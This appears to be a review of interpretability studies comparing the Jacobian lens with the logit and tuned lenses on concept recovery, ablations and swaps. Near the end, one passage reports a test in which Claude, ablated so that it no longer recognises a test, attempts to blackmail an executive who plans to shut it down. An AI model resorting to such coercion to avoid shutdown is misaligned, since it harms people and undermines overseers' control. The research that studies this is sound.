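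A second Jacobian lens for Mamba-2, which Wang and Reid fitted to the model's recurrent state instead of its residual stream, beat the logit lens on all six sets. Mamba models use this state to carry information from token to token. The lens scored 0.795 on the order of operations and 0.706 on typos. This is good evidence that the recurrent state contains intermediate concepts, but it doesn't show that the Jacobian reads a given vector better, because the two lenses read different vectors. The logit lens can't read the recurrent state, since $W_U$ applies only to the residual stream.

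The Jacobian lens did worst on Nemotron 3.5, a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention. It beat the logit lens there on only one of the six sets.

### Layers and cut-offs

Two studies with other tasks show how much the comparison depends on where researchers look and how they count.

The first concerns arithmetic that a model does without writing anything down. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Between the question and the answer they inserted filler, such as ten dots. They used the logit lens to look for each number and the sum, then checked whether a Jacobian lens fitted on 100 texts would reveal more. For every layer and position, they measured how often the right number ranked first among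 all whole-number tokens. These are the best results on the 244 examples that the model answered correctly:

| Hidden value | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | Where both peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 78.7% | 77.5% | Layer 50, at the label before the dots |
| Second number | 57.8% | 59.8% | Layer 51, at one of the dots |
| Sum | 88.5% | 88.1% | Layer 59, at the answer |

Brauer and colleagues conclude that the Jacobian lens reveals the values no earlier and no more reliably than the logit lens. The table supports the conclusion about reliability, but it can't establish the one about timing, because both lenses could peak at layer 50 even if one had already reached 60% accuracy at layer 30 and the other only 5%. The model's last layer is layer 60, so all three peaks lie in the last fifth of the network, where the two lenses also agree on Claude.

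Ranking only whole numbers also makes the task easier than finding a concept among all tokens. Brauer and colleagues had a good reason to do it, because a Jacobian lens for DeepSeek V3 that targets the final layer raises the scores of all number tokens together throughout the first two thirds of the network. This could improve the lens's result on a full-vocabulary measure such as pass@$k$ even if the lens didn't favor the correct number over other numbers. If the same happens in other models, it could account for some of the Jacobian lens's lead on arithmetic. Wang and Reid also targeted the final layer, and repeating their arithmetic comparison with numbers alone would show whether this affected their Pythia results.

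The second study, *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), looks at specific middle layers to test whether a language model that gives in to a majority still represents the reasoning behind its original answer. The model first completes a statement such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted participants then insist on a wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answers again. Nobody mentions Spain, the intermediate step, which Ni and Zou call the bridge. They look for it in the hidden state just before the second answer.

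Their score is how often the bridge was in the top 100 tokens, minus how often an unrelated control entity was, averaged over a fixed range of layers. This has an advantage over pass@$k$, because a lens gets no credit for ranking all countries highly. They also registered their hypotheses and layers before collecting the test data. When the models gave in, the two lenses scored as follows:

| Model | Layers | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens's lead without the top-100 cut-off |
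|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 0.85 | 0.06 | Remains |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 0.22 | 0.00 | Disappears |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 0.24 | 0.05 | Reverses slightly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 0.03 | 0.00 | Remains |

The Jacobian lens has a large lead in the first two columns of scores, but the way the layers were chosen limits what that lead shows. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou picked layers where the Jacobian lens had already beaten the logit lens by at least 0.25 on separate development data. For these two models, the comparison can only show whether a known advantage persists when the model gives in. Their original rule selected only layer 62 for Qwen3.6-27B. The Jacobian lens read the bridge much better there (0.73), but its lead over the logit lens was only 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

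Gemma is a better test, because Ni and Zou chose its layers without considering the logit lens and predicted that the lenses wouldn't differ. When Gemma answered alone, the scores were close, at 0.82 and 0.78. When it gave in, the logit lens's score fell to 0.05 and the Jacobian lens's to 0.24. The bridge seems to have become harder to read with either lens, especially the logit lens.

Ni and Zou also compared the ranks of the bridge and the control directly, without the cut-off (last column). In Gemma, the Jacobian lens ranked the bridge about seven times closer to the top than the control, and the ratio for the logit lens was slightly larger. But the logit lens mostly ranked the bridge outside the top 100, where it did not count towards the score. In this model, both readouts distinguish the bridge from the control, and the Jacobian lens differs mainly in ranking the bridge nearer the top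 of the list.

That could matter to someone who reads only the top of the list, but few people read 100 tokens per layer. With a cut-off of 10, the Jacobian lens scored 0.12 on Qwen3.5-4B and 0.00 on the other three models. In most of these cases, a researcher who didn't already know which country to look for would have missed it with either lens.

Llama's low scores depended on the conversation. When Ni and Zou hid the model's first answer from it, the Jacobian lens scored 0.25 in the same layers, 0.21 higher than the logit lens. Under this condition, it also scored 0.22 to 0.38 higher than the logit lens in the other three models.

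### Next-token scores and the GPT-2 replication

The most negative result comes from the beginner's blog post on GPT-2 mentioned earlier. The blogger checked how highly each lens ranked GPT-2 small's top next-token prediction at earlier layers. Across 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse at 22 of 23 layers and better at the other by a single rank.

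The blogger had first fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 texts, so they refitted it on 150, but the results changed little. With the refitted lens, the median rank of the right token was 11,184 at the earliest layer and still 405 eight layers later. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43 in the original run.

The blogger also tested a commenter's claim that token frequency partly explains the Jacobian lens's output. Both lenses include the fixed scores described earlier, which GPT-2 adds to every token and which tend to be higher for common tokens. Subtracting these scores made both lenses much worse, and the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer. At layer 0, the Jacobian lens's median rank for the right token worsened from 2,759 to 40,992. A random ordering of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have given a median of about 25,000, so the lens did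 worse than chance there without the fixed scores.

These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from too few texts or from token frequency. But the measure is agreement with the model's next token, which the Jacobian lens doesn't aim to predict. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests on Claude, the Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token for most of the network, yet it found more intermediate concepts on all six sets. The GPT-2 result confirms a weakness that the developers had already reported.

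The blogger's second measure is closer to the purpose of the Jacobian lens, which counts effects on later tokens. It scores the readout at layer 9 against the next five tokens of the text. The Jacobian lens was worse at all five distances, by about 8 to 9 nats. If these are differences in average log-probability, it typically gave the right token a probability several thousand times smaller.

A gap this large probably reflects differences in confidence more than in content. Giving every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8 nats per token. The Jacobian lens could only have done better than that if the logit lens predicted a token five positions ahead with a loss below 3 nats, which is hardly possible. The Jacobian lens must therefore have given very high probabilities to wrong tokens. It has no constant term and no training to keep its probabilities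 realistic, so log-probability penalises it heavily. Comparing ranks would have been fairer. Even then, a lens could identify the topic correctly and still score badly, because most of the next five tokens in ordinary text are words such as "the" and "of".

The blogger also found that the fit depends heavily on the first few tokens of each text. In GPT-2, leaving out the first 16 positions improved the Jacobian lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. A few extreme positions evidently distort the average, though removing them didn't change which lens performed better. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving out the first positions made no meaningful difference.

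Which lens better predicts the model's next token also varies by model. *JLence*, an informal reproduction on a laptop, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens tied with or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens did better through the middle and later layers. At layer 19, for example, it matched the model's top token 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. On Gemma-2-9B, the Jacobian lens did better in layers 19 to 26, but the logit lens overtook it in later layers.

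The same project uses a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens ranks "Paris" between 12th and 62nd by layers 8 to 10, while the logit lens ranks it below 50,000th in the middle layers and doesn't find it until about layer 22. But "Paris" is the next token here, and Gurnee and colleagues criticised the tuned lens for reading out the next token early. The Eiffel Tower is also in Paris, so the model could associate the two without first identifying the country. The intermediate concept is "France", which the Jacobian lens ranks between second and fourth from layer 25 to layer 40 of Gemma-2-9B, but *JLence* doesn't report the logit lens's rank for it.

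### Explanations of the disagreement

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | What the lens had to find | Layers | Jacobian lens compared with logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude | Concepts in six sets | Best layer | Better on all six |
| Nanda | Qwen3.6-27B | Concepts in new versions of the six sets | Not stated | Two clear replications, two failures |
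| Wang and Reid | Pythia, Mamba-2, Nemotron | Concepts in the original six sets | Best layer | Better on six, three and one |
| Brauer and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | Numbers, ranked among numbers only | Best layer and position | Within 2 points |
| Ni and Zou | Two Qwen models, Gemma, Llama | The bridge in the top 100 | Range fixed in advance | Better on all four, barely on Llama |
| *JLence* | Two Qwen models, Gemma | Next token | Every layer | Better in the middle of the larger models |
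| GPT-2 blog post | GPT-2 small and medium | Next token and the next five | Every layer; layer 9 for the next five | Worse almost everywhere |

Researchers have most often tested the explanation that the lens had too little fitting data, and they have found little support for it. Besides the refit on GPT-2 and the tests on Claude, Wang and Reid compared their Pythia lens with an earlier one fitted on only 16 texts from another source, and the scores differed by at most 0.016. Ni and Zou refitted their lens for Qwen3.5-4B on dialogue, on mixed text and on 100 Wikipedia texts, and the readouts changed by about 0.02 or less.

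The choice of layers explains part of the disagreement. In Qwen3.6-27B, with the same lens and task, the Jacobian lens has a clear advantage in layers 52 to 55 and almost none at layer 62. This matches the pattern on Claude and suggests that tests using the best layer, including those on DeepSeek V3, tend to underestimate the advantage. But the choice of layers can't explain the results on Mamba-2 or Nemotron, where the logit lens outperformed the Jacobian lens in some of the best-layer comparisons.

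The Jacobian lens's lead also depends on the cut-off. When Ni and Zou raised the cut-off from 100 to 500, the lead on Gemma shrank from 0.19 to 0.07, and it disappeared when they compared ranks directly.

The prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Reid got very different results from three models using identical prompts and scoring. Model size doesn't seem to explain those results either. *JLence* and the GPT-2 post reached opposite conclusions about whether the Jacobian lens improves with scale, but both looked at next-token prediction rather than intermediate concepts. Of the models tested on intermediate concepts, Pythia has 2.8 billion parameters and Nemotron has 30 billion, although Nemotron uses only about 3 billion for each token.

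The architecture is a more plausible cause. Pythia and Mamba-2 are almost the same size and were both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The main difference is that Pythia has attention and Mamba-2 has a recurrent state. But this is only one pair of models, and Wang and Reid warn that comparing existing models doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

It is still unknown why the Jacobian lens falls behind on multilingual prompts and the order of operations in Mamba-2, but an outlier in the model's residual stream is not the cause. One entry is about 128 times as large as the median entry, and the corresponding row of the lens matrix gives many lens vectors a shared component, which could make tokens hard to tell apart. However, setting that row to zero lowered the lens's score from 0.362 to 0.335 on multilingual prompts and from 0.460 to 0.417 on the order of operations.

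## Are the mapped directions the ones the model computes with?

Recovery scores measure how often an expected concept appears in a lens's readout. They can't show that the model uses the lens's direction for that concept, because a hidden state can hold information that no later layer uses. In an experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian lens's readout about equally often whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked about a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

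The lens named the right language in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on what it had found. The continuation may have been unaffected because the edit left the passage's own tokens alone, so Claude could still have picked up the language from them. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its hidden states and see what happens to the output.

### Three ways to edit a hidden state

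Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a lens vector. If $\hat v$ is the lens vector scaled to length one, the edited state is

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Steering adds a multiple of the lens vector, and a negative multiple suppresses the concept. A swap exchanges how much the state contains of two words, a source $s$ and a target $t$. Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two coordinates, an operation they write as $\sigma$:

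$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c) = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s).$$

The swap doesn't change the part of the state at right angles to both lens vectors. It uses the pseudoinverse to find the coordinates because lens vectors overlap. Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3, 0, 5)$. Then $h$ is $3v_s$ plus a vector at right angles to both lens vectors, so its coordinates are 3 and 0. The inner product of $h$ with $v_t$ is 1.8, even though $h$ contains none of the target, because $v_s$ and $v_t$ overlap. The swap changes the coordinates to 0 and 3, which makes the state $(1.8, 2.4, 5)$.

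In the second form of the equation, the edit is proportional to $c_s - c_t$. If the state contains little of either word, the swap hardly changes anything, so its failure is weak evidence about what the model uses.

Errors in the lens vectors also weaken ablation. If a lens vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the direction the model uses, ablating it removes only $0.5^2$, or a quarter, of the concept. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda expects such errors to harm interventions more than reading. Negative steering can compensate for the incomplete removal, but it also adds more of the error. His team had this problem with Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean", which the Jacobian lens showed when Qwen 3.6 27B read ambiguous sentences. Ablating their lens vectors did little. Strong negative steering made the model miss puns and rhymes more often, but Nanda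 cautions that general damage to the model is hard to rule out as the cause.

### Ablations and swaps on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues ablated each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured how far Claude's output distribution moved. On multi-hop questions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence was about twice as large for the Jacobian lens as for the logit lens or the tuned lens. (They write in one place that they edited only the position where they read the lens, and in another that they edited every position.)

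This result is weaker than it looks because the Jacobian lens vector for a word is the direction that raises the word's score most on average for a given amount of change. A large effect on the output therefore partly follows from how the vector is defined. The divergence also doesn't show whether the model lost the intermediate concept or only became less likely to output some word.

A broader ablation guards against part of this problem. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active Jacobian lens vectors, except any for the unedited model's ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero when they did this over the widest range of layers. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a given text barely changed. On grade-school maths problems, performance fell much less when the model could write out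 its steps than when it had to answer directly, as expected if the ablation removes intermediate results.

Swaps are more specific, because each one should produce a particular new answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, it answered 6. They repeated this on 50 two-hop questions with randomly chosen targets from the same category. The answer implied by the new intermediate became the top prediction in 54% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a difference of eight questions. Swaps along the logit lens's and tuned lens's vectors succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

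Another test checked whether the same edit affects several kinds of later computation. In one example, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the answer for China each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Success varied widely, from 42 of 48 swaps for countries to none of 48 for number words.

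Doubling the edit's strength raised the total to 101. In the example above, a double-strength swap would take the source coordinate from 3 to −3, so it does more than replace one word with another.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the unedited state had a low cosine similarity with the source word's lens vector. The formula nearly guarantees this, since a small coordinate makes a small edit. They offer two explanations for the failure on number words, and the swap results fit both. Claude may handle small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors of the number tokens.

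### Splitting a concept into two parts

A successful swap shows that a direction can affect the answer, but another direction for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded Claude's hidden state just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector with a nonnegative sum of 16 Jacobian lens vectors. This sum, the vector's J-space part, accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

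The researchers used the parts in a simple task, in which Claude thinks of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then names it. Before Claude names the item, they swap it for another and count how often the new item reaches the model's top five outputs.

| Direction of the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
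| Remainder | 5% |

The researchers rescaled all the edits to the same size, so the table compares the effect per unit of length. It doesn't show what each part normally contributes, because the J-space part of the original vectors is only about a quarter as long as the remainder. A second experiment partly addresses this. The researchers told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it, then added one of the parts to its hidden states and asked what it noticed. Claude named the concept nearly as often with the J-space part as with the lens vectors. It rarely did so with the remainder, even at several times the strength.

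They also repeated the swaps of the remainder while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run. The swaps then had no effect, which suggests that even the 5% depended on later layers moving the concept into the J-space.

In both tasks, though, success means that the model outputs the concept's name. The Jacobian lens picks out directions that make a model output particular words, so its vectors should do well. A version with two-hop questions is more informative because the model has to output something other than the concept's name. For each hidden intermediate, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied it in different ways, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. The J-space part now carried about 10 to 15% of the variance. Over 90 questions, swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, compared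 with 60% for the raw lens vectors. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% with the J-space coordinates held fixed.

So the J-space part is more effective here too, but by a much smaller margin than for naming. The researchers held fixed the coordinates of the intermediate's own token and of the tokens in its J-space part, of which there could be 25. This affects how to interpret the drop from 28% to 6%, because if the tokens for China included "Beijing", holding their coordinates fixed would stop the model from forming that answer by any route.

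### Pushing an answer or changing a fact

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) presents a viewer for editing hidden states and uses it to compare the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model. The paper tests two edits on prompts that list examples and end with an incomplete one, such as "Q: France / A:".

The first, which they call a push, steers the hidden state at the last token towards a chosen answer, such as "Tokyo". The vector they add is as long as the hidden state itself. The second edit is a swap at the token "France", where they replace France with Japan and leave the model to work out the capital. Their formula differs from Gurnee and colleagues'. They first measure how much of the old word the state contains, $a = h\cdot\hat v_{\text{old}}$. They then remove that amount and add twice as much of the new word:

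$$h' = h - a\,\hat v_{\text{old}} + 2\,|a|\,\hat v_{\text{new}}.$$ To see how much a single edit could achieve, they also copied the whole hidden state from a prompt with Japan in place of France.

| Task | Logit-lens push reliable from | Jacobian-lens push reliable from | Jacobian-lens swap | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
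| Word to antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

("Reliable" means that the word became the top prediction for at least 90% of items.)

The logit lens's direction is much better for making the model say a word. At the layers where it worked best, it succeeded on every item, while the Jacobian lens's direction succeeded on at most 7%. This is because the residual stream carries a vector added at the last token to the unembedding largely unchanged, and the unembedding uses the logit lens's direction to compute the word's logit.

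The result was the opposite for changing a fact that the model reasons from. At the layers where the Jacobian-lens swaps worked best, swaps with the logit lens's directions succeeded only 2% of the time for capitals and 16% for companies. Random edits of the same size succeeded at most 1% of the time. The Jacobian-lens swaps were small, moving the state by 1 to 5% of its length. The two lenses' directions for the same word had an average cosine of 0.06 at layer 8 and 0.31 at layer 20, so swaps with them are different edits.

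For antonyms and translations, both lenses worked in 7% of cases or fewer. The hidden state contained the information, since copying the whole state worked in at least 80% of cases, but the directions that the lenses assign to the words did not. At layer 4, the Jacobian lens ranked a country first or second at its own token, but ranked the words in the antonym and translation tasks about 200th.

Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over texts blurs words with several meanings. Words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, tended to rank worse, with correlations of 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translations. But common words tend to have more senses, so word frequency could also explain the worse ranks.

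The edits also work only if they are made early enough. After about layer 21, even copying the whole state at the country's token no longer changed the answer, because the necessary information had already moved to later tokens. For some words, the meaning was readable with the Jacobian lens only after that point.

The study's two-hop questions show that the effect of a swap also depends on its token position. With the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens finds "Texas" both at "Dallas" and, in later layers, at the final "is". Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento". Such swaps succeeded for 92% of US questions and 98% of questions about other countries, compared with 38% and 25% using the logit lens's directions. At the final token, the same edit succeeded at most 8% and 22% of the time. On the Dallas question,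 the final-token edit made the model answer "California".

Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the state is readable at the final token but that the model doesn't use it there. But the model may use a different direction at that position, or too few layers may remain to get from the state to its capital. A failed swap can't distinguish these possibilities, as the antonyms show. The study also covers mainly one small model and only questions that the model answered correctly.

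### Do the edits only make the model say a word?

The main objection to all these experiments is that the lens vectors are derived from effects on output tokens, so an edit along them may only push the model towards certain outputs. In the simplest version, the edit just promotes the new word, so swapping "spider" for "ant" would make Claude say "ant". Claude says "6" instead, and Gemma says "Sacramento" rather than "California" when the edit is at the right token. The poor results of the Jacobian-lens push also count against this version, since a direction that only promoted a word should be good at promoting it.

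A subtler version is harder to dismiss. Nanda considers the possibility that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, and that the model adds this to a direction for capital cities. Suppose each lens vector is the sum of a part for the place ($f$ for France, $g$ for China) and a part for the kind of word ($k$ for a country, $m$ for a capital). Then

$$v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}} = (g + k) - (f + k) = g - f = (g + m) - (f + m) = v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}}.$$

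Swapping the countries would change the hidden state in the same direction as swapping the capitals, so the edit would succeed without the model computing the capital from the country. This makes the high success rate on country facts somewhat weaker evidence, because such regularities seem most likely for countries.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the intermediate swap worked only because it contained part of the answer. They swapped either the intermediate or the answer in different ranges of layers. If the explanation were right, the two edits should start to work at the same depth. On Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. Nanda finds this convincing, and it is what we would expect if the model first identifies the spider and then retrieves its number of legs.

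However, this comparison doesn't control for the size of the edits. A swap's size is proportional to how much of the source word the state contains, so an answer swap does almost nothing in layers where the answer hasn't yet appeared. An intermediate swap is larger in those layers, so even a small overlap with the answer's direction could affect the result. Giving both edits the same length would be a fairer test.

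Nanda's experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B doesn't support the reply. His team scored each swap by how much it raised the probability of the new correct answer, and swapping the answer scored higher on multi-hop facts than swapping the intermediate. If he is right that the facts were too easy because their pairs are linearly related, the objection is correct for Qwen on these questions. That doesn't show the objection is correct for Claude, but a successful swap on facts about capitals is poor evidence against it in any model. Zahedi and colleagues asked two-hop questions only about capitals and didn't compare their swaps with swaps of the answer.

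Arithmetic offers a cleaner test, because the same number can be an intermediate result at different steps. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Sonnet 4.5 goes through 21 and 42 to reach 49. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced 42 with 63, the top prediction became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. An overlap between the vector for 63 and one particular answer can't easily explain why replacing 42 gave 70 and replacing 21 gave 133.

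This is a single prompt, though, and swapping the first two numbers, 4 and 17, had essentially no effect. The arithmetic results also did not replicate on Qwen.

For a similar prompt on Opus 4.5, the researchers also changed the intermediate values without using lens vectors. They averaged hidden states over prompts in which the first sum had some other value, subtracted the average for prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer around layer 71 (out of 100), and the corresponding edit for 42 worked around layer 79. The Jacobian lens shows the two numbers at the same depths. This match supports the timing of the readout, but it isn't evidence about whether the lens has the right directions.

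Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name a country that the sentence does not describe. If the lens vector for "France" only promoted the word, as the objection holds, ablating it should make the model less likely to say "France". Ablating the implied concept's vector in layers 38 to 54 instead made the model wrongly name that concept about five times as often, across 63 such items. Ablating the vector for another concept in the same category had a much smaller effect. The model could still name France when asked to, so it seems to need this direction to identify the answer to avoid. In layers 75 to 92, the same ablation did make the model less likely to say "France", as the objection predicts.

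The objection is strongest when the model writes a long response. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ablated the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They take this as evidence that recognizing the test helps restrain the model.

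Nanda points out that the ablation may only have stopped the model from writing such words. Once a response includes "this is a test", the rest is likely to be consistent with that, so blocking the words could change the behaviour without changing whether the model had already classified the scenario as a test. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail even in responses that didn't mention a test. Banning the same words from the output while leaving the hidden states unchanged would show how much of the change comes from the words.

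## Do the readouts say more than the raw hidden state or the words of the prompt?

A lens readout helps an observer only if they couldn't learn the same thing more easily by reading the text or training a classifier on the raw hidden state. This is true even if the model uses the lens's direction. For example, when a lens shows "fake" while a model reads a suspicious email, someone who had only read the email might have guessed the same word. Researchers have rarely tested a lens against either alternative, and where they have, the Jacobian lens's advantage has been small or uncertain.

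### What a linear map can add

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe with weights $w$ on the translated state $Jh$ instead of $h$. Its score is

$$w\cdot(Jh) = (J^\top w)\cdot h,$$

which is the score of a probe on the raw state with weights $J^\top w$. A linear probe can therefore find nothing after translation that another linear probe couldn't have found before it. The reverse is true only if $J$ is invertible. In the early layers of Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens vectors lie almost entirely in a small subspace, so the map discards most of the state there. (The full readout also includes a softmax, so a score based on token probabilities isn't linear in $h$. It is still calculated from $h$ alone.)

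The hidden state, in turn, is calculated from the text. If a model reads the same text twice, it produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors. For a fixed model, and for anything $Y$ that an observer might want to know, this gives

$$I(Y;\,Jh) \le I(Y;\,h) \le I(Y;\,\text{text}),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Someone with the text, the model's weights and enough computing power could work out everything that the lens shows.

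A map can make information easier to extract. Suppose hidden states have two entries, only the first of which matters, and a researcher has one labelled example of each class: $(1, 3)$ is positive and $(-1, -3)$ is negative. The simplest probe uses the difference between them, $(2, 6)$, as its weights. It gives a new positive example, $(1, -3)$, a score of $2 - 18 = -16$ and wrongly classifies it as negative. If a map first sets the second entry to zero, the weights become $(2, 0)$ and the new example scores 2, which is correct. With more labelled examples, a probe on the raw states would learn to ignore the second entry, and the map would no longer help. If the second entry had mattered instead, the map would have destroyed the information.

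A lens needs no labels, and it can show a word that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe trained to detect deception can detect only that. How much these advantages matter depends on what the alternatives could have found.

Baselines that use only the prompt's text also vary in ability. A word-count classifier can't work out that $3^2 - 2$ is 7, but another language model can. A lens that beats the word-count classifier gives information that isn't obvious from the prompt's words, but a competent reader might still have inferred it from the prompt.

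### Controls for prompt words

Several experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* bear on whether the Jacobian lens merely repeats the prompt. In one, Claude was told to think about something else while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. When the topic was citrus fruits, the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the task was to evaluate $3^2 - 2$, it showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Without such an instruction, the target word almost never ranked first at any layer or position.

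The copied sentence evidently doesn't produce these words by itself. But removing the instruction also removes the name of the topic, so this baseline can't separate the effect of being told to think about the topic from the effect of reading about it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tried prompts that mention the target without any instruction. For topics and arithmetic, mentioning the target was enough to rank it first on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. When the prompt told Claude not to think about the target, it still ranked first about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it.

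Calling the target irrelevant to the task lowered the rate to well below that of a mention on every model tested. These prompts also contain the target's name, so the readout depends on more than whether a word has occurred. But a person who read the prompt would also know that the topic was irrelevant.

In another experiment, the prompt names both strategies, "repeat" and "switch". Claude sees a history of choices between A and B, learns that the last outcome made it happy or sad, and has to decide whether to repeat its choice or switch. Only words for the appropriate strategy appear strongly in the lens readout. Counting "repeat" and "switch" in the prompt wouldn't reveal the decision, although counting "happy" and "sad" would.

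The cleanest of these controls puts one of two questions before the same passage. The first asks Claude to predict the next word, and the second asks it to name a property of the text, such as the part of speech that should come next. Because the question comes first, it can affect how Claude processes every token in the passage. In one example, Claude correctly predicted an adjective when asked for the next word, but "adjective" was never among the lens's top ten tokens. When Claude was asked the second question, "adjective" was in the top ten at three positions in the passage. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for verb tense, dialect, register, grammatical number and tone.

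This control rules out the passage as the source of the difference, because its words are identical in both cases. The difference could still come from the question, which is also part of the prompt. A question about parts of speech makes "adjective" a likely word for anyone reading with that question in mind, so someone who saw both the passage and the question could plausibly predict the difference without the lens.

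### Information the readout leaves out

The same experiment shows that the lens can miss information in the raw hidden state. Claude's next word fit the property under both questions, for instance "colour" in a passage with British spelling. The hidden states must therefore have carried the information each time, but the lens showed the property's name mainly when the question asked for it.

Line lengths give a similar result. When Claude continues a passage with fixed-width lines, it breaks its own lines at roughly the right column, so it must keep track of how many characters it has used. Across eleven passages, the lens showed almost no number tokens during this task. In one passage, number tokens appeared at twenty positions when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and at even more when they asked which letter the number starts with, which Claude could answer without writing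 the number.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directly with probes. They showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation, with 24 items for each property. For the probe, they took the difference between the average hidden states for text with and without the property, and removed the part in the J-space.

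The instruction raised the lens's score for the property's name by several standard deviations, while the probe's output stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Text that actually had the property moved the probe's output by three to six standard deviations, but for some properties the name still ranked far down in the lens. For example, a past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations without bringing "past" near the top of the lens's ranking.

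The comparison is slightly unfair to the lens, since removing the J-space part makes the probe less likely to respond to whatever the lens responds to. The instruction might have changed an ordinary probe's output more. Someone who wants to know what language the code is in would still do better with the probe, because the lens shows what Claude has been told to imagine, which the prompt already states.

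Raw hidden states also held their own in Belrose and colleagues' test on prompt injection, where translation with the tuned lens added little.

### The same text in different models

If two models read the same prompt and their readouts differ, the prompt's words alone can't explain the difference. Gurnee and colleagues used this to compare Claude with the base model from which Anthropic trained it. In one prompt, a user has taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. Before the user has asked anything, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" in Claude, but "pain", "now" and "feels" in the base model. With a dose of 1,000 mg, Claude's words change to "safely", "safe" and "maximum".

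A pharmacist would make the same judgement from the text, but the readout also shows that this particular model has represented the danger before starting its reply. In role-play conversations, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the trained model's readout just before it replied, but never in the base model's. The word "disclaimer" didn't appear in any of the conversations.

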